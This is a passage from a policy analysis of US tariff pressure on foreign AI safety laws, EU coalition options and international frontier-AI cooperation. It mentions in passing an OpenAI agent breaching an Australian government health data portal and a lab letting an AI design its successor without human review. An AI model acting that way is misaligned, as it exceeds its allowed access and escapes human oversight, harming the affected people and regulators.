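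A tariff threat over the AI Act's testing duties would fit the ACI's definition of coercion well, because the definition covers threats as well as measures already in force. The US could reply that it is legitimately concerned about discrimination. Lutnick's approach in Brussels is harder to classify, since he offered relief from steel tariffs that the US had imposed on other grounds.

If the EU retaliated, it probably could not do so by failing an American model in a safety test, because response measures under the Anti-Coercion Instrument (ACI) may not interfere with official decisions based on scientific evidence. This safeguard is useful because American officials would otherwise have good reason to distrust test results during a trade dispute.

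### Why the EU has never used it

The EU had not used the ACI as of November 2026, despite repeated calls to do so, according to Denar.mk's *Европската Унија разгледува нов трговски инструмент против Кина*, which relays a Politico report. The most serious attempt came in January 2026, when Trump threatened tariffs over Greenland, a Danish territory. The European Parliament and President Macron called for its use, but the Commission had not opened a formal examination when the threat lapsed, according to European Law Blog's *A ‘Section 301 à l’Européenne’ for Semiconductors*.

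On digital rules, politicians have only issued warnings. After Trump's August 2025 threat, Macron said that tariffs over European digital regulation would amount to coercion and that Europe would respond. No formal examination followed, and there seems to have been none over the AI Act either.

Escalating the dispute would hurt some member states much more than others. Horn argues in *Antitvångsinstrumentet* that the effects of activating the ACI are hard to predict and would fall unequally on member states, and that it is most useful as a deterrent. In *Europe needs new trade tools*, Zurstrassen and Schaupp (2026) also see the constraint on using it as political rather than technical. However, the ACI becomes a weaker deterrent each time the EU declines to use it.

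The Global Trade Policy Observatory's *Putting a Price on Economic Coercion* counts 27 public cases of economic coercion against EU member states since 2016. The broadest case hit or particularly exposed seven states. A formal EU determination of coercion needs the support of 15, so it would always have required votes from unaffected governments. By contrast, a tariff on all EU goods over the AI Act would hit all 27 members, though unequally.

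Mediafax's *UE vrea să restricționeze accesul copiilor la rețelele sociale*, citing the Financial Times, reports that tariff threats also influenced how the Commission approached individual cases against American companies and exposed internal divisions. One official said the EU avoids needless provocations on technology. Anthony Whelan, the EU's most senior competition official, denied that such pressure stops it from opening investigations.

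The Observatory proposes that the Commission decide whether coercion exists, while member states control the response. It argues that the finding itself costs nothing. That is true economically, but a formal accusation could still anger Washington, and governments would want a say before the Commission made one.

France and Germany want to go further. On 5 October 2026, they asked for a rapid-response tool, with China as the likely target, according to The Straits Times' *France, Germany push for EU rapid-response trade tool* (2026). Under their plan, the Commission could start countermeasures unless a qualified majority of member states blocked them. This would be much closer to the automatic retaliation in the game. Eleven days later, EU leaders asked the Commission for new trade tools. These still had no legal text, trigger or scope, and many states may resist giving Brussels such powers,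 according to The Straits Times' *Why a ‘killer switch’ to tackle Europe’s trade issues with China* (2026). The Commission plans to present its proposal on 9 December.

It has also announced a solidarity mechanism, due the same month, for member states that face coercion or trade retaliation. If the mechanism has enough money, it could work like the side payments in the game.

### What middle powers have signed, and what they have only proposed

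| Initiative | Status | What it offers a country with an AI law |
|---|---|---|
| EU digital partnerships with Japan, South Korea and Canada, 2022–2023 | Signed, not binding | Regular talks, including on AI |
| EU–Singapore digital trade agreement, May 2025 | Signed, binding once in force | Common rules on data and source code |
| Dialogue between the EU and the Pacific trade pact, November 2025 | Joint statement | Talks about trade rules |
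| EU–Canada memorandum on AI, December 2025 | Signed, not binding | Cooperation on AI adoption and computing |
| EU trade agreement with Brazil and its Mercosur partners, January 2026 | Signed, binding once in force | Another market for exports |
| Statement by eight European countries over Greenland, January 2026 | Joint statement | A precedent for solidarity against tariffs |
| Mark Carney's speech at Davos, January 2026 | Speech | A proposal to link the EU and the Pacific pact |

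The Comprehensive and Progressive Agreement for Trans-Pacific Partnership (CPTPP), a Pacific trade pact, includes Japan, Canada, Australia and the UK. Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney argued that middle powers that negotiate alone with a great power end up competing to be the most accommodating. He also spoke of cooperation among democracies on AI. His argument matches the game, but a speech does not stop Canada or any other country from making a separate deal.

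None of these initiatives obliges a government to keep an AI law, compensate a partner for American tariffs or retaliate on its behalf. The trade agreements may help most, although they barely concern AI. In the game, if new export markets cut each country's loss from the American tariff from $1 billion to $0.25 billion, the loss would be smaller than the $0.3 billion each country gains from its own participation. Each country would then keep the rule even if every other country dropped it.

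Researchers disagree about whether a coalition on AI is feasible, and Schwab and colleagues summarise the main positions. A Chatham House paper argues that meaningful global coordination will be possible only after a cross-border AI crisis, and only by building on existing institutions. Hodes expects "convergence through practice", in which voluntary commitments gradually turn into shared assessments and standards. Leicht thinks that using middle powers' domestic laws to constrain frontier developers is now counterproductive.

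Schwab and colleagues think middle powers cannot write binding treaties that constrain frontier developers, but can build the structures that support international agreements. The Chatham House position seems too pessimistic about small groups, because two regulators could agree to accept the same test report without waiting for a disaster or a global treaty.

The ACI could help the EU work with outsiders, because it directs the Commission to cooperate with other countries under similar pressure. But joint retaliation may not be lawful for every participant. International law clearly allows an injured state to take countermeasures, but whether other states may do so is disputed. *‘To deter and counteract economic coercion’*, a journal article, examines this question for EU members that were not themselves injured. Japan would have an even weaker basis for breaking its WTO commitments in response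 to an American tariff on Brazil. It could lawfully help Brazil in other ways, such as by giving evidence or buying more Brazilian goods.

### Four options for AI

A coalition's influence over developers depends partly on how much of their market it represents. American frontier developers sell very little in China, so a coalition's share of world GDP outside China is a rough measure. That GDP was about $98 trillion in 2025, and the EU accounted for $21 trillion, or about 21%. Adding Britain, Japan, South Korea and Canada raises the share to 34%, slightly more than the United States' 31%. These figures probably overstate the coalition's share of revenue, because Americans spend more on AI relative to GDP.

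| Option | Plausible members | Approximate share of the market | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common testing requirement | EU and South Korea, later Britain, Japan and Canada | 23%, later 34% | A member can drop the rule for a separate deal |
| Mutual recognition of evaluations | EU and Britain, later Japan, South Korea and Canada | 26%, later 34% | Developers may choose the most lenient tester |
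| Pooled access conditions in public contracts | EU, Britain, Japan, South Korea and Canada | 3%, if governments make a tenth of purchases | Members need the models too |
| Shared evaluation body | The same five, with Australia and Brazil | 38% | It may have no power to act on its findings |

*A common testing requirement* would give developers more reason to test before launch. In the earlier example, where a model earns $100 million a week, a three-week delay limited to Europe postponed $60 million of revenue. If members with 34% of the market all required the test, the delay would postpone about $100 million. A common requirement would only partly solve the problem, because the developer could still launch first in the United States.

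The political benefit would probably be larger. The US could not describe the test as peculiar to Europe if Japan and Canada required it too. But Japan prefers guidance, and neither Britain nor Canada has a frontier law, so only the 23% group is realistic soon. To cover the same models, South Korea would also have to lower its compute threshold, or the EU would have to raise its own.

*Mutual recognition* means that one country accepts another's evaluation instead of repeating it. Developers would have a reason to support this, because they would expose unreleased models to fewer outsiders and face less delay. Faveri and colleagues' roadmap for AI interoperability treats certification and assurance as the layer that could unify different national systems. Data protection offers a precedent. In 2019 the EU and Japan recognised each other's privacy laws as adequate, without making them identical,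 so that personal data could move freely between them.

The members would need to agree on a minimum set of tests, or a developer would go to whichever institute had the least demanding tests. Each regulator should also keep the right to retest a model if it had specific doubts. Mutual recognition would be easiest to defend in Washington if American evaluators could join on the same terms.

Governments could bargain together through *pooled access conditions*, agreeing to buy only from developers that accept independent testing, share information about severe risks and give notice before withdrawing a model. Public contracts are a small part of the market, though some come from prestigious customers such as health services. But a developer cannot promise access if the US Commerce Department orders it to cut foreigners off, as happened in June 2026.

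Some members have more influence over hardware. ASML is the only maker of the machines needed for the most advanced chips, and two South Korean companies make most of the specialised memory in AI processors. The ACI lists export limits among its possible responses. Threatening such limits would get attention in Washington, but imposing them would cut those companies off from their best customers and could disrupt the AI supply that Europe depends on. Export limits would also be far out of proportion to a dispute over model testing.

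*A shared evaluation body* would let countries share scarce experts and would be useful even to those without an AI law. Schwab and colleagues found that almost every evaluation body in the 20 jurisdictions they studied lacked the power to act on its findings. Pooling such bodies would not give them that power, but members could promise that each national regulator would open a formal review within, for example, ten days of the shared body reporting a severe danger.

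The shared body and mutual recognition are the best places to start. They require little of governments that fear a tariff, and they are useful to both developers and members even if the common requirement is never adopted.

### The case against a bloc

*Exposure to tariffs is very unequal.* Canada, for example, depends on American buyers far more than Brazil does. Suppose one country in the game would lose $4 billion a year from the tariff instead of $1 billion. Even if all ten kept the rule, it would be $1 billion worse off than if none did. If it left, it would be $2.7 billion better off than if none did, so the others would have to pay it $3.7 billion to stay. Its participation is worth only $2.7 billion to them, so they should let it leave. A coalition might therefore ask Canada to share test results without asking it to impose a testing duty.

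*Many members depend on American protection.* Japan and South Korea host American troops, and European governments want American help against Russia. This dependence can influence talks about AI even if US officials never mention it. The dispute over Greenland suggests that allies can still stand together on a grave enough issue, but few voters would care as much about a clause on AI testing as about a country's territory.

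*Their industries compete.* Burwell and Propp describe a split within the EU between governments that want strict autonomy and those that prefer international partnerships. A larger group would be more divided. France wants Mistral to win customers, Britain wants American data centres, and South Korean memory makers sell to Nvidia. A country could also use the coalition's safety rules to favour its own developer, which would justify Washington's complaint.

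*Each added member gives the US another way to break the coalition.* Wolf cites research finding that targets with many potential veto players are more likely to yield to coercion. If a ten-country group needs unanimity, the US can put pressure on any of the ten governments. A smaller group, or one that continues when a member leaves, would be harder to break.

*A bloc could provoke wider retaliation.* In the version of the game with joint retaliation, suppose counter-tariffs also cost each member $0.2 billion. If the US imposed its tariff on all ten anyway, each would still be $1.8 billion better off than if they had all given in. If the US tripled the tariff's cost to $3 billion per member, each would be $0.2 billion worse off than if they had all given in. USTR has already cited Brazil's preparations to retaliate as one reason for further duties.

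A formal alliance against American pressure is riskier for AI safety rules than for digital taxes, because Washington has so far focused much less on safety rules and the alliance could provoke it into targeting them. Governments would do better to present joint testing as a way to catch dangerous models and save developers from repeating tests, and to keep any plans for retaliation in their general trade policy.

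## Effects on international cooperation on frontier AI safety

Besides testing models jointly, governments could cooperate on frontier AI safety by sharing research, warning each other about accidents, agreeing on limits for dangerous models, and checking compliance. American trade pressure threatens some of these forms of cooperation more than others because they require agreement from different people.

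### What each part needs

| Part | National laws over developers | US government's consent | Developers' consent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared science | Not needed | Not needed | Only for unpublished data |
| Joint evaluation | Needed to test a model against its developer's wishes | Not formally needed, but Washington can block foreign access | Needed for unreleased models, unless a law compels access |
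| Incident reporting | Needed for reliable reports | Needed for warnings from Washington, but not for a developer's report to a foreign regulator | Enough for occasional reports |
| Common limits | Needed wherever there are frontier developers | Needed for limits on development, but not for limits on sales abroad | Enough for a promise that they can withdraw |
| Verification | Needed for access to data centres and records | Needed for sites in the US | Helpful but not sufficient |

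*Shared science* depends less on government approval than other forms of cooperation do. In the International AI Safety Report, more than 100 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio review the evidence on AI risks. The United States backed the first edition in January 2025 but not the second, which the experts still published in February 2026.

In a *joint evaluation*, institutes in several countries run the same test on the same model and compare their results. If the results differ, they look for the cause, such as a poor translation or a different way of grading answers. Institutes from eight countries and the EU tested AI agents this way in July 2025, and the US was not listed as a participant. To test an unreleased model, they would have needed the developer's consent or a law like the AI Act. Even then, an American export control could have stopped them, as the June 2026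 order against foreign access to Anthropic's models showed.

Incident reporting requires a developer to tell its own government, which then has to decide that the incident is serious enough to share and share it with other governments. Paul Triolo, a technology policy consultant, thinks the US and China would first need domestic rules that make large AI companies report incidents, and then an agreed threshold, according to *US, China plan AI incident channel* by VOA, the US government's international broadcaster.

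Suppose that developers voluntarily report half of their serious incidents, the government recognises 60% of those as serious, and it passes on 80% of the ones it recognises. The other country would hear about:

0.5 × 0.6 × 0.8 = 24%

If a law raised the first figure to 90%, the total would rise to about 43%. The inputs are invented, but a hotline works better if developers have to report.

Since November 2025, China has required network operators to report serious cybersecurity incidents within hours, a rule that should cover many break-ins by AI. American frontier developers must report such incidents mainly to states. California may pass the reports it receives to the federal government, so a state law of the kind Trump opposes could supply information for his channel with Beijing.

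*Common limits* could apply to sales or to development. The EU can forbid the sale in Europe of a model that helps people make biological weapons, even if the US government objects. It has much less power over a laboratory in California that sells nothing in Europe and lets an AI system design its successor without human review. A limit on development therefore needs American consent, and probably Chinese consent.

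*Verification* is the hardest part. One approach is for governments to declare their large data centres and let inspectors compare the chips and electricity use with the training runs on record. Large runs are difficult to hide. A modern AI chip can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and training might use 40% of that. With 100,000 chips, a run of 10²⁶ operations would take:

10²⁶ ÷ (100,000 × 0.4 × 10¹⁵) = 2.5 × 10⁶ seconds ≈ 29 days

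Satellite images and grid records would probably reveal a data centre that uses as much electricity as a small city, but not what its chips were computing. To learn that, inspectors would need records from inside American data centres, and no foreign AI law can guarantee access to them.

### The institutes, the India summit and the UN

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes first met in San Francisco in November 2024, with ten members including the US, the UK, Japan and the EU. In December 2025 it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with the UK as coordinator. The new name describes a narrower technical purpose and drops "safety", as the American institute had done six months earlier. The network never had the power to set limits, so it lost little practical authority, and the change may have made it easier for the US to stay.

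American officials have been much more hostile to anything called governance. At the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026, Michael Kratsios, Trump's technology adviser, said the US "totally" rejected global governance of AI. The United States still signed the summit's declaration, along with China and more than 80 other countries, having refused to sign the Paris declaration a year earlier. The Delhi text was voluntary and put more weight on spreading AI's benefits than on severe risks.

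In August 2025, the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts, which summarises evidence without prescribing policy, and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, with meetings planned for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027. The Assembly appointed the panel in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. The US government could not prevent the panel, but it can keep its own testers from contributing to it.

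The United States also held the G20 presidency in 2026. *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything* (Stan, 2026) reports that a White House official said the US would press the other members not to set up new AI oversight bodies. This was a diplomatic request with no known tariff threat behind it.

### Talks between Washington and Beijing

Trump is more willing to deal with China directly. He and Xi Jinping agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to launch an intergovernmental dialogue on AI (TAG24, *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said one aim was to keep powerful models away from non-state actors. In September the two governments announced a channel for AI incidents and what the White House calls the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which was to meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue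 amid AI tensions*).

In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). This is close to what the network of institutes does. It is odd for Washington to seek this from China while objecting to European rules on the same subject, but an exchange of best practices, unlike those rules, puts no legal duty on American companies.

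Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Trump announced they would set up "joint guardrails" on AI, but gave no details or timetable, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). Bessent said the two leaders had also agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)).

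No written statement from the talks includes the military understanding, as VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* points out. Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. In 2024 Xi and President Biden made a similar agreement about the decision to use nuclear weapons, and TAG24 notes that little further cooperation followed. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official quoted by VOA, thought September's limited results might already be close to the most the relationship allows.

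### Proposals for a wider agreement

Britain has the most developed plan for an agreement beyond the two powers. It takes over the G20 presidency in December 2026, and Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants the group to adopt a "Manchester Compact" at its summit in November 2027. IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards* lists its four principles:

- humans keep control of AI systems and can intervene when something goes wrong;
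- developers are open about risks and report incidents;
- independent experts assess how well companies manage the risks;
- the public benefits, for example in science and medicine.

Burnham presented the plan to a parliamentary committee on 30 November. He cited a letter from the UK's AI Security Institute, which found "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems (The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*). The institute was due to publish proposed international technical standards before the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

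The compact needs both American and Chinese approval. According to a Politico analysis relayed in enikos.gr's *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*, Burnham will probably avoid any substantial move in Miami and begin private talks instead. One insider described the plan as almost a "coalition of the willing", which suggests London might go ahead with fewer countries. Burnham said the world could not wait until November 2027 to act.

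Other governments want a permanent institution. Uuk reports that Finland and Norway lead an initiative for an international body to monitor AI safety, and that 20 other countries have signed the initiative and the EU supports it. Canada has proposed a Technology Stability Board. Both proposals contradict what Washington has been asking the G20 to do.

The European Commission has also renewed its push for a global pact. According to Uuk's summary of a Financial Times report, the Commission hopes that Trump's midterm losses and voters' anger at technology companies will make agreement easier. Commission President Ursula von der Leyen said that working with Congress offered an opening, though it would take time. But Congress cannot negotiate an international agreement for the United States, and Brussels has so far failed to persuade Trump. EU leaders held their first in-depth discussion of AI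 in November and will return to it on 5 February 2027, according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes €500b tech sovereignty plan as AI faces 2027 reckoning*.

American tariffs are unlikely to be the only reason binding AI agreements are rare, since such agreements were already rare before the trade disputes. *What Does AI Success Look Like?* (Golpayegani, Lasek-Markey and colleagues, 2026) examined 13 AI documents that international and EU bodies issued between 2018 and 2025, and the AI Act was the only regulation among them. The Council of Europe opened a treaty on AI and human rights for signature in September 2024, when Biden was president. Eighteen countries and the EU had signed it by March 2026, but none had ratified it.

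### Developers and staff who want to slow down

Some of the companies that an agreement would bind are asking for one. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that developers coordinate the pace of progress, and that governments cooperate globally. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed with the general aim and promised to match Anthropic's commitment on evaluators. Von der Leyen called for pacing frontier models a few days later (Euronews, *Von der Leyen calls for pacing frontier AI models*, 2026). According to IBTimes UK, Amodei published a second essay in November that set out principles for legislation, including audits and measures to manage the pace.

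Staff have also issued warnings, though not all have called for a coordinated slowdown. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who left Anthropic in September, told the BBC that he expected many hacking incidents in 2027, some extremely severe. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote on 22 November that AI researchers needed to depart from the "default path", which is vaguer than Amodei's proposal. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had suggested in September that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary.

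The developers could not easily arrange a slowdown themselves, because an agreement between competitors to delay their products might violate US antitrust law and none would want to wait while a Chinese rival continued. They need the US government's permission and, for a lasting slowdown, China's participation. A foreign rule that required every developer to test before release would achieve a small part of what Amodei wants without such an agreement. This makes it harder for USTR to claim that it is protecting the industry when it opposes such a rule.

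### Four ways trade coercion could do harm

In *Transatlantic cooperation on AI and national security*, the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, lists the unpredictability of US policy among the main barriers to closer work between the US and Europe, and calls a grand agreement "unfeasible now". It reports that European leaders worry that any American policy could change in a deal with China. This is evidence of distrust, but mostly over export controls. Some of the distrust predates Trump, because a Biden-era rule subjected Poland, Greece and several other EU countries to stricter chip licensing than their neighbours. No government is known to have left a safety forum or withheld test results because of American tariffs.

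Regulators may fear that Washington will call their information requests trade barriers. American officials could cite wording in the agreements on reciprocal trade that restricts demands for "proprietary knowledge". Developers may also be cautious because of Congress. In February 2025 the House Judiciary Committee subpoenaed eight technology companies for their communications with foreign governments about online speech. An AI developer might therefore be less candid with a European regulator if it thought a committee could obtain its letters. But the fear about trade barriers remains hypothetical for AI safety. The EU has questioned OpenAI and Anthropic twice about their incidents, and no American trade measure followed.

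US trade pressure could also weaken the national regulators that international agreements usually rely on for enforcement. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that the UK will seek international agreement before introducing its own dedicated AI law. If developers were then asked to report incidents under the Manchester Compact, Britain might have no law to make them do so, apart from whatever survives of its planned cybersecurity amendments. The British government reportedly delayed its frontier AI bill partly to align with Trump, which makes the evidence for this route the strongest of the four, though still circumstantial.

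The damage to cooperation depends on which regulator US trade pressure weakens. A global agreement would lose little if Malaysia gave up a testing law, because Malaysia has no frontier developer and a small market. It would lose much more if the EU stopped enforcing the AI Act, since the EU is the only authority outside the United States and China that can impose serious costs on American developers.

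US-China talks on AI safety have become tied to trade negotiations. American and Chinese teams discussed AI during economic and trade consultations in September, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). The AI incident channel was then part of an eight-point consensus that also included tariff cuts on $30 billion of goods (Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*). The two countries' trade truce runs until 10 January 2027 (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). If the truce collapsed, either side could suspend the channel to show displeasure.

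The AI talks between Washington and Beijing have so far survived their dispute over chips. Washington tightened its chip controls on 16 November, and Beijing threatened countermeasures. Three days later, both still pledged more cooperation on AI, according to the Chinese account reported in The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. In May, Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University had suggested that the governments discuss chip exports in separate meetings to improve the atmosphere. That seems sensible, because Washington's suspension of its technology deal with Britain shows that cooperation on AI can suffer from an unrelated trade dispute.

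### Why coercion may matter less than it seems

The United States has authority over most frontier developers, and China over most of the others. A limit that both agreed to and enforced at home would cover far more frontier development than a treaty among all other countries. Trump already has a voluntary accord with the leading American companies. On this view, tariff threats against the European Union or South Korea are a side issue, because neither could impose a limit on development.

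This argument largely holds for limits and verification, but much less for incidents, because accidents also happen to other countries. VOA reports that an OpenAI agent breached a government health data portal in Australia. Australia would not have received a warning through a channel between Washington and Beijing. It would need the company to report the breach, either voluntarily or under a legal duty, or a US government willing to pass the warning on.

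Another argument is that an international agreement is easier to reach when fewer national rules conflict. If ten countries adopt different thresholds and reporting deadlines, negotiators have to reconcile them, and each government will defend its own. But rules can also converge without a treaty, as they did when New York and Illinois borrowed from California. And if no other country has binding rules, the United States gives up nothing by refusing a common standard.

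Technical cooperation continued throughout the trade disputes. National AI safety institutes ran a joint test of AI agents in July 2025, just before a major American tariff deadline. Their renamed network first met in December, the same month that Washington suspended its technology deal with Britain and barred five Europeans from entering the United States. In 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute still helped Anthropic test Fable's safeguards. However, this work needs little from political leaders except permission to continue, so its success is weak evidence about whether governments will agree on common limits.

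### The precedent of aviation emissions

From January 2012 the EU required airlines to hold emission permits for every flight to or from its airports, including the part outside European airspace. The United States, China, India and Russia objected that the EU was regulating foreign companies beyond its borders, and China told its airlines not to comply. The Commission proposed suspending the rule for flights between Europe and other continents. Two weeks later, in November 2012, President Obama signed a law that let his transportation secretary forbid American airlines to take part.

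Governments then negotiated a global scheme through the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, and adopted it in October 2016 with American support. It requires airlines to pay for emission cuts elsewhere when the sector's international emissions exceed a baseline. The EU's law helped bring about the agreement, because the suspension was temporary and the EU could have restored the full rule if the talks had failed. But the global scheme was much weaker than the EU's law, since airlines did not have to pay for emissions below the baseline.

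For AI, this counts against the idea that countries would reach agreement sooner if there were fewer rules. It also suggests that the EU has more to gain from keeping its testing requirements in force during negotiations than from dropping them first. The EU could then accept a somewhat weaker global standard in return for American and Chinese participation.

The comparison fails in several ways. ICAO already existed and had almost every country as a member, while Washington opposes creating an equivalent for AI. Regulators can calculate an airline's emissions from the fuel it burns, but experts still disagree about how to measure a model's dangerous capabilities. Obama wanted action on climate change and objected mainly to Europe imposing its own scheme. Trump has said he opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, although his promise of guardrails with Xi leaves some room for an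 agreement he negotiates himself.

Timing is probably the largest difference between aviation and AI. The global aviation scheme began in 2021, nine years after the European rule, and each year of delay made a gradual problem slightly worse. AI develops faster. OpenAI released the first GPT model less than nine years before December 2026, so an AI agreement that took nine years could arrive after the accidents it was meant to prevent.

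## What a pro-regulation US government would inherit

Trump's term ends on 20 January 2029. A successor who wanted binding rules for frontier developers could quickly cancel most of his measures against foreign digital rules, because Trump adopted them without a vote in Congress. Other countries would need much longer to restore the laws they gave up.

### How each measure could be undone

| Measure | Who can undo it | How | What would remain |
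|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 memorandum on digital taxes and regulation | The president | A signature | Any findings officials made under it |
| Visa bans | The president or secretary of state | An administrative decision | Caution among officials and researchers |
| Section 301 tariffs | USTR | A published notice after consulting industry, or expiry after four years if nobody asks to keep them | Findings that a later government could reuse |
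| Section 338 tariffs | The president | A proclamation | The power to impose them again |
| Agreements on Reciprocal Trade (ARTs) | Either government | Written notice, with no vote in Congress | Nothing binding, but the partner loses its promised tariff relief |
| Export controls on chips and models | The Commerce Department | A new rule or licence | Buyers' doubts about future access |
| Foreign laws already repealed | The foreign parliament | A new law | Opposition from exporters who fear another reversal |

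A pro-regulation government could not rely on Section 301's expiry rule to end the tariffs it inherited. Under US Code's *Modification and termination of actions* (2021), a tariff lapses after four years unless the original petitioner or an American industry that benefits from it asks in the last 60 days to continue it, and a single request is enough. When the tariffs on China came up for review in 2022, USTR received 434 requests, according to International Trade Today's *USTR Says It Got 434 Requests to Keep Section 301 Tariffs Intact* (2022). The industry that asks need not care about the original dispute. If USTR had put a tariff on French wine over an AI law, a Californian winemaker could ask to keep it.

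The tariffs on Brazil began in July 2026, so they could not expire before July 2030, 18 months into the next presidency. USTR can end a tariff earlier if it considers it no longer appropriate, but a change of party does not guarantee that it will. Biden's USTR kept the China tariffs and in 2024 raised some of them to between 25% and 100%, according to a later update to Great Lakes Customs Law's *USTR Conducts 4-Year Review of China Tariffs (Section 301)* (2022). But China is a rival, and Biden was more willing to settle tariff disputes with Europe.

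Section 338, the 1930 law against trade discrimination, has become more important. In July 2026 Trump became the first president to use it, putting 50% duties on Canadian goods from wine to cement, according to Freedom Bunker's *Canada First* (2026), a repost of a market commentary. The law does not require a USTR investigation, so a president could use it against a foreign digital rule much faster than he could use Section 301.

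The White House's *Agreement Between the United States of America and Malaysia on Reciprocal Trade* (2025) lets either side terminate it on 180 days' notice. Malaysia's Attorney-General's Chambers stressed that Malaysia could leave without American consent, according to The Star's *Malaysia can terminate trade agreement with US at any time, says AGC* (2025).

A Democratic president might not want to terminate the agreement with Malaysia, because it also commits Malaysia to ban imports made with forced labour, protect labour rights and follow American export controls. It would be easier to stop enforcing the digital clauses. The US government decides for itself whether a partner has broken its promises, so it could announce that AI safety tests do not count as a breach. But the next president could withdraw that announcement. An amendment would last longer and needs only a written agreement,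 followed by both countries' domestic procedures and a 60-day wait.

A US government can't restore a foreign law that has been repealed, and replacing that law may take longer than a presidential term. The EU's AI Act took more than four years to go from the Commission's proposal in April 2021 to its first obligations for general-purpose AI models in August 2025. A foreign government that started in 2029 and moved at the same pace would finish in 2033, shortly after the next US presidential term began.

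### The tariffs over digital taxes in 2021

Biden's government inherited a dispute over digital services taxes. USTR had found that six countries' taxes discriminated against American companies, and had proposed tariffs of up to 25%, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Lawmakers Demand Immediate Trade Response to Canadian Digital Service Tax*. In June 2021 Biden's trade representative, Katherine Tai, approved the tariffs against Austria, India, Italy, Spain, Turkey and the UK, and immediately suspended them for up to 180 days.

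Tai thus used the cases Trump's officials had opened to threaten tariffs while governments negotiated a global tax reform, which would have let countries tax part of the largest multinationals' profits based on where their customers were. In October 2021, Austria, France, Italy, Spain and the UK agreed to withdraw their DSTs once the reform took effect, and to credit companies for some of the tax they paid in the meantime. Turkey and India made similar deals the next month, and USTR dropped the tariffs.

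The reform never took effect, so European countries kept their taxes. The American findings also remained in place. In his February 2025 memorandum, Trump told USTR to consider renewing the old investigations, including those into France and the UK.

A later government could treat a tariff over AI testing in the same way, suspending it while the two sides worked on a common standard. That would help exporters immediately, but the foreign government would still be negotiating under threat. If the talks failed, the next president could use the file again.

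### The withdrawal from the WTO proposals in 2023

In October 2023 Biden's negotiators dropped American support for WTO proposals to guarantee cross-border data flows, limit data localisation and protect source code. Progressive Democrats had asked for such a change. In a letter that April, Senator Elizabeth Warren and others argued that regulating Google or Amazon was "common sense", not trade discrimination (Vote Smart, *Senator Warren, Lawmakers Reiterate Concern over Big Tech Pushing Digital Trade Rules*, 2023).

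Other Democrats objected. Senator Ron Wyden of Oregon, then chair of the Finance Committee, complained that the decision abandoned democratic allies and would help China. In July 2024 the remaining negotiators published a text without the disputed rules, and the United States did not endorse it.

The US reversed course on 26 October 2025, almost exactly two years after the withdrawal, when Trump signed the agreement with Malaysia, which has clauses on both data transfer and source code. The withdrawal had only prevented a new commitment. It left the USMCA's source-code article in force and did not stop a later president from seeking the same promises from one country at a time.

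### Why it might still oppose foreign AI rules

In October 2023 Biden signed an order requiring developers to report safety tests of their most powerful models. The same month, Bloomberg reported that his State Department had criticised the draft EU AI Act. American officials warned that compliance costs would favour the largest companies, and they preferred rules on how people use AI to rules on how companies develop it. So a government can regulate frontier developers at home and still lobby against a foreign law that does the same, though Biden did not threaten tariffs over the AI Act.

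Support for defending American technology companies extends well beyond Trump's party. Wyden, a Democrat, for example, joined a Republican colleague in accepting tariffs on $1.3 billion of French goods as unavoidable, according to the Senate Finance Committee's *Grassley, Wyden Joint Statement on USTR Action on French Digital Services Tax*. He and Senator Mike Crapo, a Republican, later urged Biden to raise concerns about the EU's DMA and DSA, as Inside U.S. Trade's *Wyden, Crapo urge Biden to ‘fight’ EU digital trade policies* reports. In June 2024, when Canada's DST was about to become law, they told the Biden administration to "demonstrate the will" to use its trade tools, according to Deloitte's *Taxwriting leaders renew call for retaliatory trade response to Canadian DST*.

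The alliance has outlasted Biden's presidency. In June 2026, Democrat Suzan DelBene of Washington state and Republican Ron Estes introduced a House resolution against discriminatory digital taxes. CCIA (2026) welcomed the resolution's call to use all available trade tools, including Section 301. These examples concern taxes and platform rules, so they are weaker evidence of how either party would treat a safety test.

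Revenue is another reason to keep tariffs. Democrats want to restore health insurance subsidies at an estimated cost of $350 billion over ten years, and Wyden has not said exactly how they would pay for them, according to KLCC's *Democrats will try to roll back Medicaid cuts, stop tariffs* (2026). A narrow tariff on handbags would raise little. But the overcapacity tariffs cover most goods from the EU, Japan and South Korea, and a president who needed the revenue could keep them without challenging foreign AI laws.

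A pro-regulation government might also want to write the rules itself. Senator Maria Cantwell, who is likely to chair the Commerce Committee, has proposed enforceable standards from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), independent audits before release, and compulsory incident reports. National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules* describes the plan. If it became law, American officials would probably ask other governments to accept American audits, and might call a second European test unnecessary.

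### Why it might welcome them

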